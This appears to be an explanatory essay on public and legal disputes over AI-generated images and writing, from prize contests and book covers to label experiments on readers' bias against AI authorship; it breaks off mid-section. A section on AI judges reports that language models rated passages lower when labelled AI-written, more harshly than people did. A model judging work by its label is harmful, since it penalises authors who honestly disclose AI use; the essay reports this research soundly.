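Suspected AI use can be harder to dispute in a photograph than in a novel, because a photograph may contain visible errors. One picture that the camera maker Hasselblad shortlisted for its Masters competition in April 2026 shows a Coca-Cola bottle with gibberish on its label, standing on a café table. In *Hasselblad Masters Photo Contest Accused of Shortlisting an AI Image* (2026), PetaPixel considered the label sufficient proof that the entrant had used generative AI, and noted that brightening the image reveals a table with missing legs.

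Anyone who can read can check a label for this kind of error, so it is much stronger evidence of AI use than prose style is. These errors are becoming rarer, though, because newer image generators spell far better than those of 2022. Photographers can offer better proof than writers can that they did not use AI. Most serious cameras can save a RAW file, the unprocessed record of what the sensor captured, and image generators do not produce one. Digital painters have layered working files, but the forum moderator who banned Ben Moran dismissed Moran's offer to provide one.

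Illustrators also got angry early, and they campaign together. Michigan Public (2025) reports that Karla Ortiz, an artist who has worked with major film studios, is a plaintiff in a class action against several image-generator companies. She was among the first to sign a letter against an auction of AI art at Christie's in 2025, and in 2026 she attacked San Diego Comic-Con for allowing AI pictures in its art show. Novelists share the grievance about training data, but illustrators also face image generators that can produce a passable imitation of a living illustrator's style in seconds when anyone asks for it by name.

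Another objection is that AI images take paid work from artists. A company that generates a picture may have decided against paying someone to draw it, whereas a novelist who quietly uses a chatbot has usually not taken work from another novelist. In 404 Media's *Comic-Con Bans AI Art After Artist Pushback*, Ortiz said that companies now generate the early sketches and references themselves and ask artists only to paint over the results, which shortens the projects artists used to rely on for income. The argument is weaker for a tiny press that would otherwise have bought a cheap stock photograph, since no illustrator loses a commission.

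### Three contest entries, 2022 to 2024

In 2022 Jason Allen, a game designer, won the digital category of the Colorado State Fair's fine art competition with *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, a picture he made with the image generator Midjourney. He beat ten other entrants and received $300, according to CORDIS, the European Commission's research news service. One Twitter user compared the result to letting robots into the Olympics. Telangana Today's *AI-generated artwork that won 1st prize stirs controversy* (2022) reports that people also called Allen dishonest and accused him of hastening the death of creative jobs.

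The charge of dishonesty was fairly weak, because Allen had disclosed his method. The New York Times reported at the time that he had entered the picture as "Jason M. Allen via Midjourney", and that the fair's definition of digital art covered work made with digital technology. The two judges had not known that Midjourney was an AI program, but said they would have given him the prize anyway, and he kept it. Most of the objections concerned the category, because he was competing against people who had made their pictures by hand or with a camera. Few critics seem to have thought the image itself was bad.

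In 2023 the German artist Boris Eldagsen won the Creative category of the Sony World Photography Awards' open competition with *Pseudomnesia: The Electrician*, a black-and-white image of two women. He had made it with OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, according to Scientific American's *How This AI Image Won a Major Photography Competition*. Eldagsen turned the prize down, writing that AI images and photography "should not compete with each other in an award like this", according to Fortune (2023). He likes the technology, which he calls "absolute freedom", but wants a separate name for its images and favours "promptography".

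Eldagsen and the organisers still dispute who misled whom. In Falmouth University's *Boris Eldagsen on AI generated images* (2023), Eldagsen said he explained how he had made the picture as soon as he heard of his selection in mid-February, about a month before the public announcement, and told the organisers they were free to disqualify him. The organisers said they knew about the AI. Australian Photography's *Artist refuses prize for AI creation at Sony World Photo Awards* reports that they also said the Creative category welcomed experimental methods, from cyanotypes to the latest digital techniques. But they accused him of "deliberately misleading" behaviour, according to The Star (2023), and he replied angrily. At the ceremony he took the stage uninvited to refuse the award. In PetaPixel's *Artist Refuses Prize After His AI Image Wins at Top Photo Contest* (2023), he said he had spent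 €800 on the trip to refuse $5,000 worth of Sony equipment.

If the organisers knew in February, as Eldagsen says, then they objected to an entrant setting out to test them and saying so in public, not to an AI image winning.

In 2024, Miles Astray entered a real photograph of a flamingo, its head tucked out of sight, in the AI category of the 1839 Awards. In the caption, he hinted that only an AI could have made the bird up, then asked, "Or did I just make that up?" Hypebeast's *AI Prize Recipient Disqualified After Submitting a Real Photograph* reports that the picture took third prize and that the organisers disqualified him after he revealed that it was real. According to Đuđić's *Hasselblad Disqualifies AI image from Masters 2026 Competition, Replaces Finalist*, it had also won the public vote. Astray said he had entered it deliberately after seeing AI images beat photographs in competitions.

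Astray broke his category's rule as clearly as anyone who enters an AI image in a photography contest, and he hid it from the judges. Yet Đuđić calls this one of her favourite stories in recent photography history and the Hasselblad picture "AI slop", so concealment can't be the whole complaint. The reactions may differ partly because Astray owned up, which the Hasselblad entrant does not seem to have done. It also helped that most photographers already agreed with him.

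### Allen's copyright claim

Allen applied to register his picture with the US Copyright Office in September 2022, this time without mentioning AI. According to the Office's brief in the lawsuit that followed, *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), it learned that he had used AI from press coverage of his win. The Office asked for his prompts, but he declined to provide them and described them only in general terms. He said he had entered prompts at least 624 times before choosing an image, which he then retouched in Photoshop and enlarged with other software.

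The Office accepted that Allen's retouching added some creative work of his own, and offered to register that part if he gave up any claim to the underlying Midjourney image. He refused, lost two requests for reconsideration, and sued in a federal court in Colorado.

Both sides agree that a machine can be involved in authorship. In 1884 the Supreme Court upheld copyright in a portrait photograph because the photographer had posed the sitter, chosen the costume and arranged the light. Allen likens his use of Midjourney to using a camera, according to Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter*. The Copyright Office instead compares him to a collector who commissions a painting, gives general directions and sends back several attempts before accepting one, but is not the painter.

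The 624 prompts are Allen's best evidence of effort, but the Copyright Office uses them against him. Effort alone does not entitle someone to copyright under American law, and someone who needs hundreds of attempts to get an acceptable picture does not have much control over it. Nothing in the record suggests that the first 623 prompts affected how Midjourney handled the last one.

The Office has the stronger argument on this point, but it will lose force as people adopt newer image models. The brief itself excludes models released since early 2025, which let a user revise one picture step by step in plain English. Someone who works that way has a better claim to control than Allen did in 2022. The case was still pending in March 2026, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026).

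*Public Opinions About Copyright for AI-Generated Art* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Redmiles, 2025) describes an AI art competition with 432 participants, some of whom made images while others judged them. Participants thought that making AI art takes creativity and effort but not necessarily skill. They were most inclined to name as authors the people who used the model and the artists whose work had trained it. They gave less credit to the model or the company behind it.

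### Photography contests in 2026

Organisers have since written clearer rules. Hasselblad bans any imagery "fully or partially generated by AI" and requires shortlisted entrants to submit RAW files. The café picture was still among the work of the 70 finalists, chosen from more than 108,000 images, so either Hasselblad checked the RAW files after announcing the finalists or the check failed. Hasselblad's staff had chosen the finalists, and its jury of well-known photographers had not yet seen them.

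Commenters on Reddit, YouTube and Instagram spotted the bottle almost immediately. By 18 May, Hasselblad had removed the entrant and promoted another photographer, according to PetaPixel's *AI-Generated ‘Photo’ Disqualified From Hasselblad Masters 2026* (2026). The company published no findings, so it is not known how much of the picture was AI-generated. The entrant is anonymous and has given no public account. People also began checking the other finalists' photographs for signs of AI, which PetaPixel considered very unfair to those finalists.

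In April 2026, the Japanese lens maker Tokina withdrew the overall prize from its 2025 photo contest after a Reddit post called the winner an AI image. The file carried SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google's AI tools add to pictures. According to PetaPixel's *Tokina Pulls Photo Contest Winner After Reddit Claims it Was AI-Generated* (2026), the watermark appears whether someone generated a whole picture or used a Google tool to alter a real one. The photographer had posted a video that seems to show the same place in daylight, so he may have photographed the scene and replaced the sky. Tokina cited a "violation of the photo contest rules" without saying which rule.

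A watermark is therefore good evidence that someone used AI, but like the AI tags in Thélyson Orélien's files, it doesn't reliably show how much. Photographers have replaced skies and removed litter for decades. Under a rule like Hasselblad's, doing either with a generative tool is enough for disqualification, but the public tends to assume that an "AI image" was made without a camera.

In Hohhot, China, a picture of sanitation workers won first prize in a public photography competition before people noticed garbled text in it. The organisers cancelled the award, suspended the competition and disciplined those responsible, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Photo Wins Photography Prize, Award Revoked in Hohhot* (2026). The OECD's *AI-Generated Artwork Disqualified from Chinese Art Exhibition for Rule Violation* (2026) describes a similar case in Shandong, where an exhibition that required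 original, non-AI work removed a children's book illustration after a public outcry and an expert review. Both accounts come from a database whose summaries are AI-generated, so the details may be inaccurate.

In all four contests, the entry broke a rule, or the organisers said it did, and the entrant had apparently not disclosed the AI use. It is hard to separate the concealment from the entry's ineligibility in these cases, because an AI image can only get into a contest that bans AI if the entrant doesn't disclose how it was made.

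### Book covers and game art

The early disputes over covers mostly began with stock images. In December 2022 Tor, an American science fiction publisher, said it had licensed the picture on Christopher Paolini's *Fractal Noise* from a reputable stock library without knowing that AI might have made it. Tor kept the cover, citing production constraints. In 2023 Bloomsbury said its in-house designers had used a stock image of a wolf on a British paperback of Sarah J. Maas's *House of Earth and Blood* without knowing that the image was AI-generated.

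Designers who use stock images can plausibly say they did not know a picture was AI-generated. They buy from libraries that get pictures from thousands of contributors, and nobody may have asked how a contributor made one. The satirical newspaper The Onion had the same problem in January 2025, even though it employed its own art team. Its chief executive, Ben Collins, said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that part of an illustration had come from an AI-generated Shutterstock image, and The Onion took the picture down. Collins said that working from stock photographs "was not a problem until stock photo services became flooded with AI slop".

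In August 2023, fans noticed odd-looking art in a Dungeons & Dragons book published by Wizards of the Coast, and the illustrator said he had used AI on some of it. The company said it had not known, and told its artists to stop using AI generation in their work. It had less of an excuse in January 2024, when fans found similar faults in a promotional picture for its card game Magic: The Gathering. Wizards first insisted that people had made the picture, then admitted that the image, which came from an outside supplier, contained AI components. At least one established Magic illustrator stopped working for the company over the incident. The false denial probably harmed Wizards more than the picture did, because the company had promised its customers human art.

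Authors seldom have the final say over their covers, but a cover can make a book ineligible for a prize. In November 2025 the Ockham New Zealand Book Awards ruled Stephanie Johnson's *Obligate Carnivore* and Elizabeth Smither's *Angel Train* out of contention for a NZ$65,000 fiction prize because their covers involved AI. Nobody accused either woman of using AI in her writing. Their publisher, Quentin Wilson, said the awards had changed their rules in August, after the covers were finished.

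The awards' organisers defended the rule as a way to protect writers and illustrators. It does pressure publishers, who enter books for prizes because prizes sell copies. But it mostly hurt two writers who had not chosen their covers, which their publisher picked before the rule existed. A prize could discourage AI covers just as well by announcing the rule a year ahead, or by fining the publisher and keeping the book in the competition.

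Illustrators have had less success in court. A freelance artist alleged that Hachette had used AI to turn his copyrighted work into covers for Sandra Brown's novels. A federal judge in New York dismissed the claims because the artist had not shown that the covers were substantially similar to his art, according to Law360's *Hachette Gets AI Book Cover IP Claims Tossed, For Now*. The ruling did not depend on whether Hachette had used AI, and the headline suggests the case may continue.

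### When nobody hides the AI

Openly labelled AI art ought to escape the complaint about deception. It often draws just as much anger.

Christie's, which had sold an AI-generated portrait in 2018, opened an online auction on 20 February 2025 called "Augmented Intelligence", whose title and catalogue disclosed the use of AI. An open letter asked Christie's to cancel the sale, alleging that many of the 34 works came from commercial AI models that could have been trained on unlicensed art. More than 6,000 people had signed before the sale opened, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Artists Sign Open Letter Protesting Christie’s Upcoming All-A.I. Art Auction*, which quotes the letter's phrase "mass theft of human artists' work".

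Christie's held the sale despite the letter and reported a total of $728,784, more than it had expected. One work by Refik Anadol, an artist known for huge AI-driven projections, accounted for $277,200 of that. The remaining 33 lots averaged under $14,000 each, which is modest for Christie's. The total does not show that the public was indifferent, because an auction needs only two interested bidders for each lot, and those bidders were probably never going to sign the letter.

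San Diego Comic-Con banned AI art from its art show in early 2026, within a day of artists' objections. Since at least 2024, the show had accepted AI images if the exhibitor labelled them, did not sell them, and named any artist whose style the prompt had requested. Nobody noticed this rule for two years, according to Bleeding Cool's *After Two Years Of No-One Noticing, SDCC Changes Its A.I. Art Policy*. When artists did notice, Ortiz called it a "disgrace" to hang AI images beside the work of people who had laboured to be there. The convention then changed its rules to ban any art made "either partially or wholly" with AI.

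Tiana Oreglia, one of the artists who raised concerns, told 404 Media that the show's organiser had explained to her that the old rule banning sales was meant to discourage AI entries. She said he seemed to dislike the technology himself. The artists and the organiser may therefore have wanted much the same thing, but the artists rejected the idea that a label made AI art acceptable in a place built on their work.

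In the summer of 2026, Belfast Exposed, a photography gallery in Northern Ireland, showed *Galatea*, a series of AI-generated images by Johnny Sheridan, a recent graduate of Ulster University. The series satirises AI and misogyny through the story of a man's failing romance with his robot girlfriend. Critics called it "AI slop" and demanded that the gallery remove it and apologise, and some called for a boycott. The gallery did not give in. Creative Bloq's *Everyone in this AI art row has a point* reports that its chief executive, Deirdre Robb, defended the work and that the gallery held a public discussion with politicians and a photography professor on 24 July. Sheridan defended the series in Digital Camera World's *It took far more than pressing a button* by pointing to the effort it required, as Allen had done for his own work.

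Other galleries have shown AI work with little trouble. May (2026) reports in *The National Portrait Gallery is hosting AI portraits* that the London gallery hung AI-generated images by the designer Es Devlin that June. Creative Bloq suggests that several recent shows avoided a row for different reasons. At the Guggenheim Bilbao, Anadol used a model trained on 35 million architectural images compiled by his own studio. Serpentine South in London presented AI as a subject of study. *Taken AI*, a browser piece that invites the public to overwrite a Van Gogh with prompts, was not presented as a finished work. None of these reasons applied to Sheridan, who used general-purpose software trained on scraped pictures and exhibited the results as finished pieces. Anadol's use of his own data would answer the complaint in the Christie's letter. But Anadol is also famous, unlike Sheridan, who was exhibiting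 in a photography gallery, where visitors may expect work made with a camera. There are too few exhibitions to tell which of these differences explains the reaction.

### A real Monet with an AI label

In May 2026 an anonymous artist who goes by SHL0MS posted a detail from a real Monet on X and said he had just generated it in Monet's style, Fortune (2026) reports. The painting was a *Water Lilies* of about 1915 that hangs in Munich. He added the site's "Made with AI" label and asked people to explain in detail why the picture was inferior to a real Monet. Many people replied, complaining of poor composition and an "incoherent muddle" of greens, and one wrote more than 700 words on its failings.

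Some people were not fooled, including the art historian A.V. Marraccini, who recognised a late Monet from the brushwork and named a similar painting in New York. Kendric Tonn, an oil painter, defended the picture's depth and called it "a very credible Monet". Both relied on physical details of the paint, while many of the critics offered judgements of taste that nobody could check as facts.

Fortune reported in its headline that 6.7 million people tore the painting apart, but that is presumably the number who saw the post. Those who replied chose to do so, and SHL0MS had asked them to find faults, so it is impossible to tell from their replies how much of the criticism was due to the AI label and how much to the request.

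## Experiments that change only the label

SHL0MS's Monet stunt had no comparison group. To find out how much of the scorn came from the "Made with AI" label, he would have had to show the same picture, with the same request for criticism, to people who knew Monet had painted it. Psychologists make this comparison in label experiments. They show people the same work, tell one randomly assigned group that a person made it and another that an AI model did, and ask everyone to rate it.

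Every group judges the same work, so its quality cannot explain a difference in ratings. Random assignment also spreads AI enthusiasts and sceptics roughly evenly across the groups. If the gap in ratings is too large to be chance, it must come from what people believed about the maker. Comparing real AI stories with real human ones could not show this, because the stories would also differ in plot, style and other ways. The researchers do have to mislead some participants, such as those told that a person wrote a chatbot's story, and they normally reveal the truth at the end.

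### Sixteen experiments on stories and poems

Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans, who work at American business schools, began testing labels on creative writing soon after ChatGPT came out. Their first paper, *Art-ificial Intelligence* (2023), reported that disclosing AI use had no meaningful effect on ratings of creative or descriptive writing. They withdrew it in June 2024, by which time they had collected far more data.

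The larger project, *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026), consists of 16 preregistered experiments with 27,491 participants. Preregistration means that the researchers filed their plans before collecting the data, so they could not quietly choose the most favorable analysis afterwards. Readers gave a text lower ratings when they believed an AI model had written it or helped to write it. The average drop was 6.2%, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*.

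In a typical experiment, Americans recruited online earned between $1 and $1.75 for reading a short poem or story by ChatGPT and answering questions about it. The researchers told some of them that an AI model was the author. They told most of the others that the author was "a participant in a prior study", although the first experiment credited "a poet". Readers usually preferred an anonymous amateur to AI, so the penalty does not depend on comparing AI with an admired writer.

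The researchers spent most of the project trying to eliminate the penalty. They first compared first-person with third-person narration, poems with prose, and cheerful pieces with sad ones. They also replaced human characters with animals, aliens and robots, reasoning that readers might mind AI authorship less if the story was not about people. In one experiment, alien characters reduced the penalty in creativity and enjoyment, but the effect did not appear when the researchers repeated the test with new stories.

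Raj and colleagues also varied the task, asking some of 3,590 participants to judge a text as art and others to judge its objective quality and coherence, but the penalty was similar in both groups. Reading an article beforehand about AI's impressive emotional or intellectual abilities had no reliable effect. Giving the AI a name, a gender and a picture seemed to increase the penalty in one experiment, but two repeats found no such effect. The repeats are the most useful part of the project because, with this many attempts, a few will appear to have an effect by chance.

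"We really tried at different points to 'break' it," Raj told Dolan (2026), in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*.

The final experiment tested whether readers penalise AI only when the writing is mediocre. The researchers used five winners of a Writer's Digest short story competition from 2018 to 2022, which people had presumably written without AI. They told each of the 1,572 participants that the author was a person, an AI model, or a person using an AI model. The AI and collaboration labels each lowered the stories' appeal by 0.39 points, after adjusting for which story people had read. A writer who admits to using AI may therefore gain nothing by stressing that a human was involved, at least when the description is as vague as "using an AI model".

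The data come from March 2023 to June 2024, so they are weak evidence of how people react now. Berg and his colleagues consider it an open question whether the penalty will fade. The survey in Sweden suggests it has not faded there, since more people were negative about AI in books in January 2026 than a year earlier.

### Earlier findings on pictures

Studies of images had found the same pattern. In *Humans versus AI* (Bellaiche, Shahi and colleagues, 2023), 149 people rated 30 AI-made pictures, each randomly labelled "human-created" or "AI-created". The AI label had the least effect on how much people liked a picture (0.17 standard deviations), more on how profound it seemed (0.47) and the most on how much money they thought it was worth (0.61). A standard deviation measures how far ratings typically spread around their average.

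Horton, White and Iyengar (2023), in *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity*, ran six experiments with 2,965 people and also found that the AI label lowered judgements of price and skill the most. In their first experiment, more than 70% of participants said they could not have told the AI-labelled pictures from the others without the labels, but they still rated the AI-labelled pictures lower.

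Part of that effect came from letting people compare the two labels. When each participant saw only one kind of label, the AI label still reduced estimates of price and skill, but it no longer made pictures seem less colourful or complex. People also rated a painting with a human label more highly if they had just seen one with an AI label than if they had just seen another with a human label. Bellaiche and colleagues showed everyone both labels, so their figures may overstate the effect on a gallery visitor who sees a single AI picture.

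*Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* (de Rooij, 2025) pooled research on visual art up to September 2024. It found that the AI label carried a small penalty in ratings of emotion, beauty and basic visual impressions, and a moderate one in ratings of meaning and skill. Results varied widely between studies. *Bias against AI art is so deep* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the penalty was larger online than in laboratories or real galleries, and that many of the studies presented AI as an artist working alone, which is not how most artists use it.

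De Rooij also found a weaker penalty among younger people, but young adults were the most hostile group in both the Pew and the Swedish surveys. The surveys are more recent, so young people may have changed their minds. Or they may object to AI art in principle but judge individual pictures fairly generously.

### A study that found no penalty

In *Know Your Author* (June 2026), Todasco and Cesare reported that author labels made no reliable difference to how readers rated short fiction. They had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write two summery stories of about 200 words. Each participant read one story, which was credited to "J. Taylor, an American short fiction writer", credited to "Claude, an AI system specialized in creative writing", or shown with no author line. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how creative and original the story was, how much they enjoyed it, and how likely they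 were to recommend it.

The researchers excluded people who could not recall the author or answer a question about the plot, which left 254 participants. The average of the four ratings was 4.72 with the human label and 4.52 with the AI label, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

The result looks like a contradiction of Raj and colleagues, but the difference between 4.72 and 4.52 is a fall of about 4%, not far from 6.2%. It is also about 0.14 standard deviations. A common rule of thumb gives the number of people each group needs for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of d standard deviations:

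people per group ≈ 16 / d²

For a gap of 0.14, the answer is about 800. Todasco and Cesare had 77 people in the human group and 83 in the AI group. If the true gap were 0.14, a study of that size would detect it only about one time in seven. It could reliably detect only a gap of about 0.45, which is much larger than anything Raj and colleagues found in these comparisons:

| Experiment | Human label | AI label | Fall | Fall in standard deviations |
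|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raj and colleagues, ChatGPT stories (1,280 people) | 5.73 | 5.29 | 8% | 0.34 |
| Raj and colleagues, ChatGPT stories (665 people) | 5.76 | 5.44 | 6% | 0.25 |
| Raj and colleagues, prizewinning human stories (1,572 people) | 4.94 | 4.58 | 7% | 0.20 |
| Todasco and Cesare, Claude stories (254 people) | 4.72 | 4.52 | 4% | 0.14 |

The results in the top row exclude readers given a humanising description of the author. The numbers of people are totals for each experiment, including groups that saw other labels or descriptions.

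The margin of error around Todasco and Cesare's gap runs from a fall of about 0.64 points to a rise of about 0.24. That range includes every fall in the table as well as no change, so the study is weak evidence against the penalty. It is better evidence against a very large penalty, since a fall of a whole point would almost certainly have shown up.

In their experiment, stories with no author line got the lowest rating of all, 4.37, which does not fit neatly with a penalty for AI labels. If readers assume by default that a person wrote what they are reading, these stories should have scored about as well as J. Taylor's. Todasco and Cesare note that removing the line also removed any sense of an author, which may have mattered by itself. But the groups were small enough that the order of the ratings could be due to chance.

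The exclusions also complicate the comparison, because dropping more people from one group than another can undo some of the balance that random assignment creates. Among people who read one of the two stories under J. Taylor's name, 27% failed to recall the author, compared with 12% in the other groups.

### Effort

Todasco and Cesare's labels had an enormous effect on one answer. Asked how long the author had spent on the story, readers typically guessed 148 minutes for J. Taylor and 6 minutes for Claude. Readers who saw no author line guessed 75. (These are geometric means, which keep a few guesses of several weeks from swamping the rest.)

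The effort heuristic is psychologists' term for the habit of judging a work better when it seems to have taken more time or labour. It would explain why artists accused of letting a machine do the work so often reply by saying how much work they did, as Jason Allen did when he cited his 624 prompts. In Todasco and Cesare's data, readers who guessed that the story had taken longer to write tended to enjoy it more, including those who believed that Claude had written it. The correlation across all groups was a modest 0.29.

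But the AI label cut the estimated time by a factor of more than 20 and barely changed enjoyment. If effort mattered as much as the correlation implies, the label should have lowered enjoyment by 0.6 to 1 point, depending on the story. Something may have offset the loss, such as pleasant surprise that a machine could write this well in six minutes. Consistent with this, when Raj and colleagues compared readers who thought a text had taken equal effort, the AI label slightly raised its ratings in some experiments.

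The correlation could also run the other way, with people who enjoy a story assuming that it took a long time to write. To rule this out, researchers would have to change the stated effort directly, for instance by telling some readers that J. Taylor spent ten minutes on the story and others that he spent ten days. Todasco and Cesare recommend an experiment of this kind.

Viewers may also value effort more when they attribute it to a person. In a second study, Bellaiche and colleagues asked 148 people how much effort each picture had taken. Each extra point of perceived effort went with about twice as much extra liking when the picture was labelled as human-made as when it was labelled as AI-made. Todasco and Cesare found no such difference for stories, though their groups were small.

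### Authenticity

Raj and colleagues favour a different explanation, that readers find AI writing less authentic. In every experiment where they asked about authenticity, the AI label lowered authenticity ratings, and this drop accounted statistically for most or all of the penalty. With the prizewinning stories, the label's effect shrank from 0.39 points to 0.07, too small to distinguish from zero, when the researchers compared readers who gave the same authenticity score.

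This kind of analysis, called mediation, can suggest a cause but cannot prove one. The researchers changed only the label, and readers rated authenticity in the same questionnaire as the story's appeal, so someone who dislikes the word "AI" may have given lower scores on every question. Several other measures could also account for the penalty, including how much readers liked the author and how capable of emotion they thought the author was. Raj and colleagues prefer authenticity as the explanation because the analysis supported it every time they measured it. But authenticity may be a good summary of several related reactions rather than a separate cause.

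Evidence from creators makes the authenticity account more plausible. In *Made in the Image of the Creator?*, Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg (2026) asked people to recall something creative they had made alone and something they had made with AI. Participants in the two studies described here used AI at least twice a week, so they did not avoid it on principle. The 201 Americans in the first study rated how authentic they had felt at an average of 6.14 out of 7 when working alone and 4.95 when working with AI. The 250 Britons in the second gave almost identical ratings. Both groups also reported more guilt and shame about the AI-assisted work, although the levels were low.

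The British participants rated their AI-assisted work only slightly lower in quality (4.92 against 5.38). The difference was much larger when they rated whether it contained their love (3.92 against 5.60), a question the researchers borrowed from earlier studies of why shoppers prefer handmade goods. Love explained more of the gap in authenticity than effort, quality, uniqueness or price did.

Each person in these two studies described two different works, so the studies were not label experiments. People may save the projects they care about for themselves and give the tedious ones to a chatbot, which could explain some of the difference in how much they loved the two works. But the creators knew exactly how they had made both, and many felt they had put less of themselves into the AI-assisted one, so a reader who suspects the same is not necessarily being irrational.

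### Beliefs about creativity and attitudes to AI

Millet and colleagues measured how strongly people believe that creativity is uniquely human in a series of experiments on art and music. According to PsyPost's *Artworks are perceived as less creative and aesthetically valuable* (2023), participants in one experiment felt less awe at an AI painting when it was labeled as AI-made than when it was labeled as human-made, but the whole difference came from those who held the belief strongly.

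This account would explain why labels affect judgments of profundity and skill more than judgments of beauty. A sunset can be beautiful without anybody intending it, but a profound picture seems to need someone who meant something by it. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea in *Where does the bias begin?*, using AI paintings that people could not reliably tell from human ones. Some participants had to remember a four-digit number while looking at each picture, which left them little attention for reflection. The penalty was much smaller for them than for people who could think the picture over. Wang and colleagues conclude that the bias arises mostly when viewers stop to work out what a picture means. But remembering the number may also have distracted participants from the label, which would reduce its effect.

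Explanatory texts of about 30 words, like those on a gallery wall, also narrowed the gap between the labels. This is one of the few remedies in these studies that worked. Raj and colleagues did not try it with fiction, where readers would probably find it rather odd to be given a note explaining the story's meaning.

A simpler explanation is that people who dislike AI also dislike what it makes. In Todasco and Cesare's study, readers' willingness to recommend a story rose by 1.17 points for each standard deviation increase in how positive they were about AI if the story carried Claude's name, but by only 0.39 points if it carried the human name, J. Taylor. Readers with a low opinion of AI preferred the human label, but those with a high opinion did not. The label's average effect across all readers can be close to zero even when many of them react strongly.

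Music gives similar results. In *Perception of AI-Generated Music*, Stammer, Strauss and Knees (2025) played AI-generated tracks to 178 people and found that their attitude to AI was the best predictor of how much they liked the music. However, the researchers asked about attitudes only after each person had heard 18 tracks, so enjoying the music could have improved someone's opinion of AI. The paper also describes earlier label experiments on music, which had conflicting results. In one series, the AI label reduced liking for classical pieces but not for electronic ones, perhaps because listeners already expect electronic music to sound machine-made.

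Attitudes are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Horton and colleagues found that people marked down AI-labelled pictures whatever their general feelings about AI. Raj and colleagues found no consistent difference by age, gender or familiarity with AI tools, although people can be familiar with a tool and still dislike it. If attitudes matter as much as Todasco and Cesare's figures suggest, the size of the penalty depends on who takes part. Most of these studies recruited people through online platforms whose members tend to be comfortable with technology, so the audience at a literary festival might be much harsher.

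### AI judges show the same bias

Language models also mark down work with an AI label, and more heavily than people do. For Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, a study first posted in 2025, 556 people and 13 AI models compared passages in pairs. One passage in each pair came from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that tells the same trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. The other was GPT-4's attempt at the same style. The judges had to choose the one that matched the style better, with no labels, correct labels or swapped labels:

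| Share choosing GPT-4's passage | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| AI models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |

In blind evaluation, people slightly preferred GPT-4's writing to Queneau's. Correct labels removed that preference and swapped labels increased it. Haverals and Martin measure the bias as the difference between the results with correct and swapped labels, which was 13.7 percentage points for people and 34.3 for the AI models. This difference is roughly twice the effect of adding a label, because it compares a label that hurts GPT-4 with one that helps it.

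The labels also named Queneau, so people may have been deferring to a famous writer rather than to a human one. Haverals and Martin repeated the experiment with the plain labels "Human-authored" and "AI-authored", and again with "an award-winning AI" against an unnamed human. The bias remained about as large, but they ran those checks only on the AI models, so Queneau's reputation could still account for part of the bias people showed.

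Some explanations of the penalty, such as fear of losing income to automation or loyalty to a favourite novelist, do not easily account for the AI models' bias, because a language model has neither motive. Haverals and Martin suggest that models absorb the prejudice from what people have written, and from the human preferences that companies use to train them. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen had shown a milder bias with the news article that Cheong and colleagues gave them. If editors or prize organisers use a chatbot to sort submissions, an author's honest note about using AI could lower the chatbot's assessment of the prose even if the AI use did not affect its quality.

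### From a lower rating to a public scandal

A 6% fall in ratings would do little visible harm to most books. It would lower an Amazon average of 4.1 stars to about 3.85. Differences this small, whether in star ratings or in how profound pictures seem, do not explain why Hachette cancelled *Shy Girl* or why people call for boycotts of galleries.

A small drop in the average rating can still produce many more furious readers. If ratings follow a bell curve, about 2.3% of readers give ratings more than two standard deviations below the average. If everyone's rating drops by a quarter of a standard deviation, about 4% fall below that same line. For a novel with a million readers, a few hundred very angry ones are enough to fill a social media feed for a week. The AI label can also make readers disagree more, as it did in Todasco and Cesare's study. *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect*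 (2024), which compared different levels of AI help, found that disclosure often increased the variation in ratings as well as lowering the average.

The experiments also leave out most of what makes people angry. The researchers stated the author's identity at the start, so no participant discovered a lie, whereas readers of *Darkhollow Academy* found a chatbot's reply in the middle of a love scene. Creativity ratings also don't measure complaints that the model learned from pirated books or that a publisher should have paid an illustrator. Someone could rate an AI story 6 out of 7 and still want the magazine that printed it to apologise. Wang and colleagues make this point about their own work, noting that ethical objections to AI art are not failures to appreciate it.

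The participants also knew, or thought they knew, who had made the work, whereas readers of a novel suspected of involving AI do not. Horton and colleagues came closest to testing that situation when they told one group that some of the pictures were by AI, without saying which. That group rated the pictures as less skilful than a group that saw no labels did, though no less likely to count as art. Doubt alone can therefore make an artist's work seem less skilful, even if the artist never used AI.

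Participants rated the works alone. They did not watch a three-hour video calling the story slop before reading it, and they could not gain followers by criticizing it. Todasco and Cesare's participants were paid $2 for about five minutes of reading, so they had no reason to feel cheated out of the price of a book. Raj and colleagues once offered people an extra writing sample if they gave up a 10-cent bonus. The label made no detectable difference to how many accepted, but the offer required them to give up very little money.

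J. Taylor does not exist, so there was also no real author to blame or defend. By contrast, readers on BookTok rallied around H.M. Wolfe because they already loved her novel, and strangers attacked Thélyson Orélien by name until his own publisher asked them to stop.

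## Whether fame protects a creator

In most label experiments, participants judge a creator they have never heard of, such as the invented J. Taylor. In real disputes, some creators are much more famous than others. Jerry Falade had never published a novel when his agents withdrew his book after losing confidence in his answers about AI. Anthony Horowitz, who has published dozens of novels, talks openly about asking ChatGPT for facts. Fame may protect creators, but there are also good reasons to expect the opposite.

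In *Artists and writers are often hesitant to disclose they've collaborated with AI*, Joel Carnevale (2026), who studies reputation at Florida International University, describes how fame could either help or hurt a creator who uses AI. People tend to interpret the actions of someone they respect generously, so an established artist who tries AI may look forward-thinking where a novice would look incompetent. But audiences also hold established creators to higher standards. If people admire a composer for originality and personal expression, using AI can seem inconsistent with those qualities.

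### What "protection" could mean

The claim that fame protects creators may mean that a famous person's ratings fall less than an unknown person's after both admit the same use of AI. A weaker version is that the famous person is still rated higher afterwards, even if both ratings fall by the same amount. The claim may also concern practical consequences, such as whether the publisher keeps the book.

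These invented ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, show how the answers can differ:

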